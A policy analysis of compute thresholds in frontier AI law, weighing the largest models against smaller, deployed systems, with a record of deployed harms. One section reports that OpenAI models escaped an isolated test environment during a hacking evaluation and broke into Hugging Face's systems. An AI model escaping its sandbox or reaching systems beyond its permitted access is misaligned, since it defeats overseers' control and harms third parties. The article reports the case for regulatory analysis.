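# Should frontier AI rules focus on the largest models or on smaller, widely deployed ones?

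## How rules single out the largest AI models

Frontier AI regulation consists of the laws and voluntary commitments that govern the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program and reason across many subjects. Nearly all of it dates from 2023 or later. A model's danger is hard to judge until someone has built and tested it, so legislators in the European Union and three US states use the amount of computation that goes into training as a proxy, because developers can work it out beforehand. Developers take on extra duties when a model exceeds a set amount. Critics say this misses smaller models, specialised models and finished products, where much of the recorded harm occurs. Defenders reply that new dangerous abilities appear first in the largest models, and that the compute threshold is only a first filter.

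This debate mixes together three distinctions. Large models take more computation to train than small ones and usually have more parameters, the internal values that training adjusts. Developers train models, while deployers use them in a product or service, as a bank does when it screens loan applicants with a model it bought. Recorded harm has already reached someone, unlike anticipated harm, such as a model's help with a biological weapon.

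These contrasts do not always coincide. A very large model may serve a billion people, while some small ones may never be released. One company can be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. Anticipated harm can also quickly become recorded harm. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the year after California passed its frontier law, models exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to external databases. So if most recorded harm comes from deployed products, that may be a reason for the law to focus on deployers, whatever the size of the model they use, but it is not in itself a reason to focus on small models.

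### What training compute measures

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens it to the distance a car has travelled, as opposed to the car's speed. For language models, researchers use a rule of thumb:

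training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. As each token passes through the network, each parameter takes part in roughly two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about four more, for a total of about six operations per parameter for each token.

For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the product is 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is below the EU's threshold of 10^25 and about a sixteenth of the 10^26 that the US states use. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model (anyone can download and modify it), has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25, above the EU threshold and well below the American one. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning,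 2025) gives estimates of 3.8 × 10^25 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 5 × 10^25 for Google's Gemini Ultra, each the largest model of its year in the paper's data. Both also fall between the two thresholds, so neither would count as a frontier model in California.

The formula works poorly for image generators, which apply the same parameters many times across one picture, so it is easier to estimate their training compute from chip time. The developers of the first Stable Diffusion model, released in 2022, reported about 150,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips. An A100 can perform at most 3.12 × 10^14 operations a second. If training used 30% of that, a common assumption, the total comes to about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, or 1/200 of the EU threshold. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) reports that European Commission guidelines start to treat a model that generates text, images or video as general-purpose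 at 10^23 FLOP, which is also above Stable Diffusion's total.

Whether a model crosses a threshold also depends on which computation is counted. Most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run, the long first phase on broad data. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* explains that the AI Act also counts other computation, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. A developer that uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP on the main run and 2 × 10^24 on generating synthetic data for it would therefore cross the European threshold, although the main run alone would not. The state laws count the original run plus fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but do not mention synthetic data.

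Legislators had practical reasons to choose training compute as the measure. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and an outsider can check it afterwards. Because large runs cost many millions of dollars, a high threshold also exempts universities and small firms. The same article concedes that compute does not track every risk and recommends using it to trigger further scrutiny. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarises a stronger critique by the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who calls such thresholds shortsighted.

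### From a description to a number

The first international definitions of "frontier" AI set no numerical threshold. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries and the EU used the word for highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, and for some narrow AI that could cause comparable harm. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, kept the comparison with the most advanced models and extended it to "models or systems", but left out narrow AI. A specialised biological model could therefore count as frontier AI under the Bletchley definition but not the Seoul one.

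This sort of definition keeps up with the technology automatically, but a developer may not know when training starts whether the model will qualify. The AI Act combines the two approaches. It defines the relevant capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, then presumes that any general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP has them. The developer may contest the presumption, and the Commission may designate a model below that threshold on other grounds, such as its number of users. The American statutes don't provide for such designations, so a model at or below 10^26 FLOP is not a frontier model under them.

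| Instrument | Compute line (FLOP) | Revenue or spending test | Main duties | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Report training, security measures and safety-test results to the government | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | 10^25 | None | Notify the Commission within two weeks; evaluate the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents | Duties began in August 2025 |
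| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Heavier duties above $500 million a year | All: transparency report, incident reports within 15 days. Large: published safety framework, risk summaries | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Same as California | Close to California's, with incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Same as California | Close to New York's, plus yearly independent audits | Takes effect 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
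| Federal FRONTIER Act | 10^26 | Two higher tiers, by revenue and AI spending over 36 months | All: transparency and incident reports. Large: framework and yearly audit. Very large: licensed outside verifier | Bill, introduced July 2026 |

California's law became the pattern for the others. DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) dates it to 29 September 2025. The governor had vetoed an earlier compute-based bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI legislation, the law covers anyone who trains a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, whatever their revenue. These developers must publish a basic report on the model, report critical safety incidents and refrain from misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only a "large frontier developer",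 with over $500 million in annual revenue including affiliates, must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing such risk.

New York originally used compute to define the large developers in its upper tier. A later amendment replaced that test with California's revenue figure and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, as reported in Wiley's client alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's bill text (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* both repeat California's definitions almost word for word. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies the yearly audit as the main Illinois addition.

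All three states also limit their rules by kind of harm. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control. A hiring tool that discriminates against thousands of applicants falls outside this definition even if the model behind it took 10^27 operations to train, so lowering the compute threshold would not bring it in. California's legislators wrote in their findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may then call for additional legislation.

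The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the federal bill, measures company size by both revenue and spending on AI development. A large frontier developer is one that, over the previous 36 months, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The "very large" tier requires more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. A start-up with $100 million in sales and $2 billion in training costs would fall outside the upper tier in all three states but within the federal bill's large tier. The federal test seems better if the aim is to reach well-funded laboratories before they have many customers.

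The bill's method of updating its thresholds is harder to defend. Officials could raise them by regulation but not lower them. Yet the bill tells officials to take account of gains in algorithmic efficiency, which let developers reach the same ability with less compute. The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes every year from 2027, but only the legislature can make them.

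The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) adds that the bill would bar states from imposing new duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, but would still let them regulate deployers and users. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill was introduced on 23 July 2026 and referred to two House committees.

### Federal access before release

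In early June 2026, without waiting for Congress, President Trump signed an order to set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, as Allison Mollenkamp reported for CQ-Roll Call. Developers may give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, interpreted the order in *A view from DC* as a turn toward oversight of the most powerful models, at least on national security.

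Federal oversight has been less voluntary in practice. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis in the legal publication Lawfare called the result a de facto licensing system. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework, so outsiders know little about how officials choose which models to review. The state laws are weaker in that none requires government approval before a release, but their criteria for whom they cover are public.

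### How many models the lines will catch

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year as computing gets cheaper and budgets grow. To estimate how many, Kumar and Manning started from the world's total supply of AI computing, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of two sources' figures, 3.4 and 6.3. They assigned 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after. They divided that share among models of different sizes in the proportions they found for 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, about 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest. They ran the calculation 1,000 times, varying uncertain values such as the growth rate and the largest model's share of each year's total.

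In one forecast, the estimated number of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 is between 103 and 306, with a median of 165. For 10^26 FLOP, the range is 45 to 148 and the median is 81 (both ranges are 90% intervals). When the method was applied to 2020 through 2023, every actual count fell within the predicted range, but the method had used data from those same years, which made the test easier. The figures cover released models worldwide, including some that neither Europe nor the United States would regulate, and they rely on a database of notable models that leaves out obscure ones.

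The research group Epoch AI had found 33 models at or above 10^25 by June 2025, according to Rijo, which fits the forecast of 32 to 64 by the end of that year. The forecast may be too high at 10^26. It put 12 to 38 models above that threshold by the end of 2026, but in July 2026 the law firm Crowell & Moring referred to "only a handful" in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. That phrase is not based on a systematic count, and many developers do not publish their compute.

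Kumar and Manning also tested a threshold that would cover every new model within a factor of ten of the largest one so far. It would cover a median of 14 to 16 models a year through 2028, with no upward trend, which would suit a regulator with a fixed staff. But the same model could be covered if released one year and exempt if released the next, merely because a rival had trained a larger one. That makes sense only if the danger comes from being ahead of other models rather than from what a given amount of compute enables a model to do.

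## Whether training compute identifies dangerous models

Compute thresholds make sense only if the compute used to train a model indicates how dangerous it may be. Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that this link is too weak to base laws on. At the time, she led Cohere For AI, the research lab of the language-model company Cohere, which published a shorter version of the argument for policymakers as *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024).

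Hooker argues that the relation between training compute and ability is not fixed. Developers who remove duplicates and poor text from their training data can reach the same performance with fewer operations. Teaching a finished model to follow instructions, use tools or look up documents adds a great deal of ability for little or no extra training compute. A new architecture can change the relation entirely, as the transformer did for language models after 2017, and Hooker expects further changes of that kind. Compute is even less closely related to risk than to ability. A compute threshold treats two models trained with the same number of operations alike, even if only one goes through safety training. Hooker accepts that larger models produce more toxic text and memorise more private data, but points out that both problems appear far below 10^25 FLOP.

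To choose a compute threshold well, legislators would need to know at what scale dangerous abilities appear. Scaling laws describe a regular relationship between training compute and loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. But loss does not reliably predict particular skills, and Hooker concludes that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities emerge at which scale. None of the policies she reviewed explained why it set the threshold at 10^25 or 10^26 operations.

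Training compute is also hard to add up. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, or experts, and the rules of 2024 left open whether to count all the experts or only the active ones. Hooker would count them all. Many products also chain several models together, and developers continue training models that other companies released. A single threshold also treats different kinds of models unequally, because models for code or biology usually need less compute than general ones, while models that serve many languages need more.

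Her last complaint is that the rules addressed future dangers and neglected present harm from the models people were already using. In July 2024, no deployed model met the American threshold and only a handful met the European one. Dozens of models now exceed the European threshold, but her complaint about present harm doesn't depend on how many models are covered.

### What the small-model evidence supports

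Hooker's main evidence comes from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. She took the best submission each day from models with 13 billion parameters or fewer. The average of those daily bests rose from 38.59% to 77.15% over two years. She also found that a growing number of larger models scored below the best small one. For example, Meta's Llama 3 8B beat Falcon 180B, and Cohere's own Aya 23 8B beat BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many parameters.

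Small models improved fast, but these comparisons are between models from different years. BLOOM dates from 2022, Falcon 180B from 2023, and Llama 3 and Aya 23 from 2024. A new small model beating an old large one doesn't show that small models beat large ones of the same age. Within the Llama 3 release, where data and methods were much the same, Meta reported that the 70-billion-parameter model scored 82.0% on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and the 8-billion-parameter model scored 68.4%.

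The leaderboard also sorts models by parameter count, which is only one factor in training compute. Llama 3 8B took more compute to train than BLOOM, which had 22 times as many parameters. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, using roughly 7 × 10^23 FLOP, while BLOOM was trained on only about 366 billion tokens, using near 4 × 10^23 FLOP. Falcon 180B is a better example for Hooker's argument, since it took about five times as much compute as Llama 3 8B, which outperformed it.

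The evidence is stronger against a fixed threshold. A small model in 2024 could match a large one from 2022, which matters if the concern is what a model can do rather than how it ranks among its contemporaries. Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically each year to a percentile of the models released, based on an index of several measures rather than compute alone.

A percentile threshold would fix the ageing problem but create others. A rule that covered the top 5% of releases would catch 5 models in a year with 100 releases and 50 in a year with 1,000, whether or not the danger had changed. Developers could not be sure in advance where the cutoff would fall, and any part of the index that relied on test results could not be calculated until the model existed. A model could also escape scrutiny merely because competing models had overtaken it, which was also a weakness of the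 relative threshold that Kumar and Manning tested.

### The case for a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, reply directly to Hooker. They agree that compute is a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk, but they think she misjudges what a threshold is for. They would use it only to pick out the models that deserve a closer look. Developers of those models would notify the regulator and test for dangerous abilities, and the test results would determine which safeguards each model needs. Precautions could also start at the threshold, provided the regulator can lift them if they prove unnecessary. Heim and Koessler add that most AI rules should not depend on training compute at all.

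Heim and Koessler value compute for that limited job for the same practical reasons as legislators did. It can be estimated early, outsiders can check it, and using it puts little burden on small firms. They add that compute correlates with capability, as the scaling laws describe, and that a developer who cuts compute to stay under the threshold will generally get a weaker model. Test results and risk estimates track danger more closely, but they come later and cost more to obtain, and the number of users is unknown until release.

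Transformer published *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* after California's governor vetoed SB 1047. The article argues that without a way to filter models, regulators would have to require expensive tests of every new one, even though most plainly pose no such danger, and that only the largest companies could afford the tests. It also says that the leading language models had consistently been the ones with the most training compute, a comparison the leaderboard data does not include.

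Under this defence, compute has to meet a lower standard than the one Hooker applies, because a filter need not rank models correctly. Its most serious errors are the dangerous models it misses. If it flags a harmless model, the developer loses some time and money on an evaluation, but if it misses a dangerous one, the law may never require anyone to examine it, at least in the American states, where officials cannot designate a model below the threshold.

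*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor asked Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes to prepare, took a position between the two. It called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary", and advised policymakers to state the outcome they want before choosing one and to provide a way to replace the metric, not just the number, as the technology changes. The California Department of Technology must consider a similar question in its yearly review of SB 53's definitions. Under the statute, it should favour definitions that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify. Compute fits both criteria well, unlike a composite index.

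### Efficiency gains raise the top as well as the bottom

Better algorithms let developers reach a given ability with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many separate tests on one numerical scale to compare models from different years, and estimates that the compute needed falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need 10^26 ÷ 6^2, or about 2.8 × 10^24, in two years. The compute needed would fall below the American threshold almost at once and below the European one after about fifteen months.

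The same improvements are available to whoever runs the largest training jobs. Heim and Koessler put the historical growth in training compute at about fourfold a year. If that continued alongside the sixfold gain, a largest run of 10^26 FLOP would develop as follows:

| Years from now | FLOP needed for today's top capability | FLOP in the largest run | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 1 |
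| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^26 | 24 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 576 |

After two years, the largest training run would use 576 times the compute needed to reproduce today's best model. A fixed threshold of 10^26 operations would still cover any new abilities that appeared in the largest runs, but it would miss today's abilities as they spread to models trained with a thirty-sixth of the compute.

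The rate is an average over many tests, so a particular dangerous skill could spread faster or slower. The rate may also overstate the progress of small developers. Davidson (2026) notes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many algorithmic improvements help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In his invented example, a technique cuts the compute needed by a tenth at 10^20 FLOP and by three quarters at 10^25. If real techniques behave this way, the largest developers gain more than everyone else.

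The right threshold therefore depends partly on when a new ability is most dangerous. If that is when it first appears, before anyone has prepared for it, a high threshold that covers only the largest training runs is reasonable. If a model that can help build a weapon is just as dangerous two years later, the threshold has to come down as training becomes more efficient. But each reduction brings in smaller companies and adds to the number of models covered, which grows even under a fixed threshold. Heim and Koessler list reasons to raise the threshold and reasons to lower it, and do not choose between them.

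### Distillation, reasoning training and inference

Regulators could correct for steady efficiency gains by adjusting the compute threshold from time to time. In a joint 2025 article, writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind describe a harder problem. When European legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90 to 99% of training compute, and more pre-training compute reliably produced a stronger model. Developers have since found other ways to use compute, some of which yield far more ability per operation.

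Reasoning training is the clearest case of a large capability gain from relatively little additional compute. After pre-training, the developer gives the model problems with checkable answers and rewards successful attempts, a form of reinforcement learning that teaches the model to work through long chains of steps. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Its reasoning model o1 scored 77% at its high-effort setting, probably with less than 10% more training compute, though this estimate assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o. DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved from 10% to 71% on a mathematics competition over 8,000 training steps, which used about a fifth as much compute as its pre-training.

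These results weaken the case for Heim and Koessler's recommendation to count only pre-training compute. They made it because later stages usually added about 1% more compute, and at most about 14%. But in 2025 the compute used for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, and it seemed likely to become the larger share of the total. Counting reinforcement learning, as the state laws do, is the better choice. But simply adding the two gives a FLOP of reasoning training the same weight as a FLOP of pre-training, even though it may add much more capability.

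Distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance and took 3% as much compute to train. Rules that count only the student's training run leave out the teacher's, even though the teacher largely determines what the student can learn. The AI Act does count the generation of synthetic training data, as the first section explained, but training the teacher takes much more compute. Still, distillation requires a strong teacher, which probably took a great deal of compute to train. Distillation is therefore well suited to spreading an existing ability to models below the threshold, but poorly suited to creating a new one there.

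Training compute doesn't include inference-time compute, the computing power a model uses while it answers. A user can let a model reason for longer, or have it produce a hundred answers and keep the best, without adding to its training compute. Tools can also make a model more useful without further training. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, makes a Claude model far more useful for software work by giving it access to a programmer's files and programs. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. By those estimates, a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold, could perform like one trained with between 4.5 × 10^25 and 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP.

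Researchers at Epoch AI and DeepMind expected frontier capabilities to keep appearing where developers use the most compute, which would let compute metrics serve as a first filter. But they worried that regulators might come to count a shrinking share of that compute.

### Frontier models below the threshold

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train (Kaplan, 2026). He wrote that public estimates of training compute had typically been too high, and that algorithmic progress had driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, although compute remained perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The 10^26 FLOP figure includes reinforcement learning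 and other post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post that cites a clarification from Anthropic (backslashN, 2026).

The word "most" allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on that post, argued that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's strongest models, in the Mythos and Fable lines, having used more than 10^26. He guessed that the first Fable 5 used about 3 × 10^26. Anthropic has not said which models used more than 10^26 and which used less.

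Even on that reading, the disclosure weakens the case for 10^26 as a first filter, because some models that advanced the frontier fell below it, and a filter for new abilities should catch those models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that most requirements of California's SB 53 apply only above both the revenue and the compute thresholds, so they do not cover a Claude model below the compute threshold, even though Anthropic easily exceeds the revenue threshold.

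It also weakens the claim that outsiders can verify compute. A cloud provider might be able to do so from its usage records, but analysts without those records had been misjudging Anthropic's training compute. Nesov had estimated 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the company's Opus 4 models, then cut his estimate to about a quarter of that.

The disclosure supports part of Hooker's case. She argued that the relation between compute and capability changes too fast for a fixed threshold, and she has been right about 10^26 FLOP. But the disclosure does not show that a model trained with modest compute can lead the field, since a model at 8 × 10^25 FLOP would still have used about 1,600 times as much as the first Stable Diffusion and would be well above the European threshold. It also does not show that Anthropic's best models came from its smaller runs. Heim and Koessler can fairly reply that they had named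 efficiency as a reason to lower the threshold, and Anthropic itself now favours 10^25. They can no longer assume, however, that the developer with the most compute will have the most capable model, since Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment during an internal evaluation of their hacking ability and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on a training compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone had left this incident outside regulation, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

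California officials gave a different reason. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, Mission Local reported. He was referring to the threshold for reportable incidents, which does not depend on FLOP. The law requires reports only of certain critical safety incidents. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that these are incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Mission Local also lists dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model, but only outside an evaluation.

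McCandlish's explanation is therefore wrong or at best incomplete. Developers usually keep their compute figures secret, so OpenAI's models may also have fallen below 10^26. But lowering the threshold to 10^25, or removing it, would not have made the break-in reportable. Legislators would have to change the definition of an incident to do that. The state's attorney general still opened an investigation into the break-in, and the Los Angeles Times reported in November that California had sued OpenAI.

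The case gives some support to defenders of frontier rules. It involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not yet released, so a dangerous ability did appear among the most advanced models of the day. The damage also occurred during an internal test, so a rule that takes effect only when a product reaches customers would have come too late.

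## What the record of harm shows about smaller and deployed systems

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 2,000 people signed it within days. The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the biases and environmental impact of large language models. Four of the paper's authors objected to the letter three days after it was published.

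Gebru, Bender and two colleagues (2023) wrote that the open letter calling for a pause on AI development ignored harm AI was already doing, including exploited workers and stolen data, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. DAIR, the research institute that published their reply, says in its summary, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, that these harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". The four wanted companies to disclose their training data and model architectures, make clear when media is synthetic, and answer for what their products generate. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reports that Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, called ignoring present harm a privilege that some people don't have.

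This argument supports regulating developers as well as deployers. Gebru and her co-authors put the burden on both the companies that build generative systems and those that deploy them, and usually only the developer can disclose the training data. They also cared about model size, though they rejected capability as the measure of danger. In a tweet quoted in the blog post *AI open letter*, Bender wrote that the risks had never been about "too powerful AI", but she also criticised the rush to ever larger language models.

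Civil-society groups made a similar complaint about the British government's Bletchley summit later that year. Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, reported that more than 100 organisations and experts, including Amnesty International, Mozilla and the American union federation AFL-CIO, had signed an open letter to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak. They objected that the summit was closed to the people most affected by AI and focused on remote risks from frontier systems, while the companies building those systems helped to shape the rules. Their examples of harm were workers fired by algorithm, unfair loan profiling, biometric surveillance and predictive policing. An opinion piece in Scientific American added wrongful arrests and discrimination in housing and health care.

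### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

None of the examples in this section required a frontier model. From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring model to choose which childcare benefit claims to check. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model learned from past claims that officials had marked as correct or incorrect. It gave each new application a score between 0 and 1, and officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores. One of the indicators it used was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials reviewing a flagged file could not see why the model had flagged it.

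The Dutch tax authority stopped payments to many families and demanded years of benefits back, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, over small errors such as a missing signature. Tens of thousands of parents suffered, many of them from immigrant families. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

A scoring model like this can run on an office computer, so no plausible compute threshold would cover it. But the model caused only part of the harm. Officials also investigated families without using it, and for years the tax authority and the courts read the law as requiring full repayment for minor mistakes. A fairer model would have flagged other families, who would have faced the same demands. A ban on using nationality as an indicator would have helped, but families also needed reasons for the decision, a real chance to appeal and repayment demands proportionate to the error.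 Only the tax authority, as the deployer, could have provided those.

### Deepfakes from downloadable models

Open-weight image generators may have no deployer to regulate, because users can run them at home. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) measured how many modified versions of these generators were available for making deepfakes, realistic fake images of real people. The researchers, from the Oxford Internet Institute, first collected data on every model tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a website for sharing image models. They found 34,439, with about 14.9 million downloads since November 2022. Users uploaded almost 2,400 of them in December 2024.

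About 80% of these models used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on that steers it toward a particular subject, such as one person's face. Some creators reported using as few as 20 pictures, and one tutorial advertised results in 15 minutes on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

For the second part of the study, the researchers took 15,349 versions of two popular open-weight model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, from Civitai and Hugging Face, and labelled each by hand based on its name and description. About 2,080 imitated an identifiable person, and 96% of those targeted women. Versions imitating a person made up 7% of the Stable Diffusion sample and 29% of the sample for Flux, which came out in August 2024. Not all the targets were famous. One "celebrity" on Civitai had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

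The researchers generated no images for ethical reasons, so the study counts tools and downloads rather than fake pictures or victims. One download could lead to thousands of images or none. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of the celebrity models "sexy" but only 0.2% "nude". Those tags may understate sexual use, since Civitai bans sexual depictions of real people, which gives its users a reason to hide that purpose.

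The first Stable Diffusion took about 1/200 of the EU's compute threshold to train. Flux's developer, Black Forest Labs, has not published a figure. Training the add-ons takes far less compute. A top consumer graphics card can perform about 3 × 10^14 operations a second in the number formats common for this work, so 15 minutes of training uses at most 3 × 10^17 FLOP, about one thirty-millionth of the EU threshold. A threshold low enough to cover these add-ons would also cover almost every student who trains a model.

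### Abuse imagery and open-weight video models

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, finds child sexual abuse material online and works to remove it. Its analysts identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of abuse in 2025, according to IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026). The number of videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. Analysts found 6,310 images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025, according to Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). Girls appeared in 98% of the 2026 images for which analysts recorded age and sex.

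The IWF calls open-source models the "tool of choice" for these offenders because the models run offline without filters or monitoring. In December 2025 its analysts found 202 modified models on one dark-web forum, including some trained to reproduce the likenesses of known victims. Some forums ban members who use cloud services such as xAI's Grok Imagine for this purpose, because the company might be able to trace them.

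The headline figures make the trend look steadier than it is. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives a total of 15,036 images and videos for 2024 and 2025 together, which implies about 7,000 in 2024, nearly all of them still images. Still images therefore fell by about a third in 2025 before rising sharply in 2026. The charity says its totals depend partly on where analysts look and what the public reports. Its analysts also believe some offenders switched from images to video after several open-weight video models came out in 2025.

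OpenAI showed realistic AI video in February 2024, before comparable open-weight models were available. This timing gives some support to defenders of frontier rules, because regulators who tested the leading commercial video systems then would have had some warning of what offenders could soon do offline. But the American frontier laws do not require tests for this kind of harm.

### A cloned presidential voice

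In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a phone call that imitated President Biden's voice and urged them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had commissioned the call. A magician made the recording with a voice-cloning service from the start-up ElevenLabs, and he told NBC News that it took less than 20 minutes and cost a dollar. The Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer $6 million, but a New Hampshire jury later acquitted him of criminal charges.

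ElevenLabs has not said how much compute it used to train its model, but Microsoft's VALL-E, a 2023 research model that can imitate a voice from a three-second sample, gives a sense of the scale. VALL-E had roughly 300 million parameters and processed about 80 billion audio tokens in training. Its training compute was around 10^20 FLOP by the formula for language models, one hundred-thousandth of the EU threshold. ElevenLabs ran its model on its own servers, so it could suspend the user's account, which the developer of a downloaded model cannot do.

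### Sexualised images from Grok

One of the largest AI developers built the chatbot used in the most prominent deepfake episode of 2026. In late December 2025, the social network X began letting users upload someone's photograph and have Grok, xAI's chatbot, alter it. Many users asked Grok to strip strangers and celebrities to their underwear. Requests peaked at 199,612 on 2 January, according to an analysis by Peryton Intelligence quoted in Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says* (2026).

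The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, or about 270,000 a day, including 23,000 in total that appeared to show children (Gilmour, 2026, *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month, according to research*). The estimate does not give the number of victims, because one person may appear in many images and some may show no real person. The nonprofit AI Forensics separately examined 50,000 posts mentioning Grok and found that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", 81% of whom presented as women (Computer Weekly, 2026).

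The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January (Ofcom, 2026), and X had introduced restrictions by 15 January. But the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) cited reports that users in the UK, France and Belgium could still generate images of real people in swimwear on the morning of 15 January.

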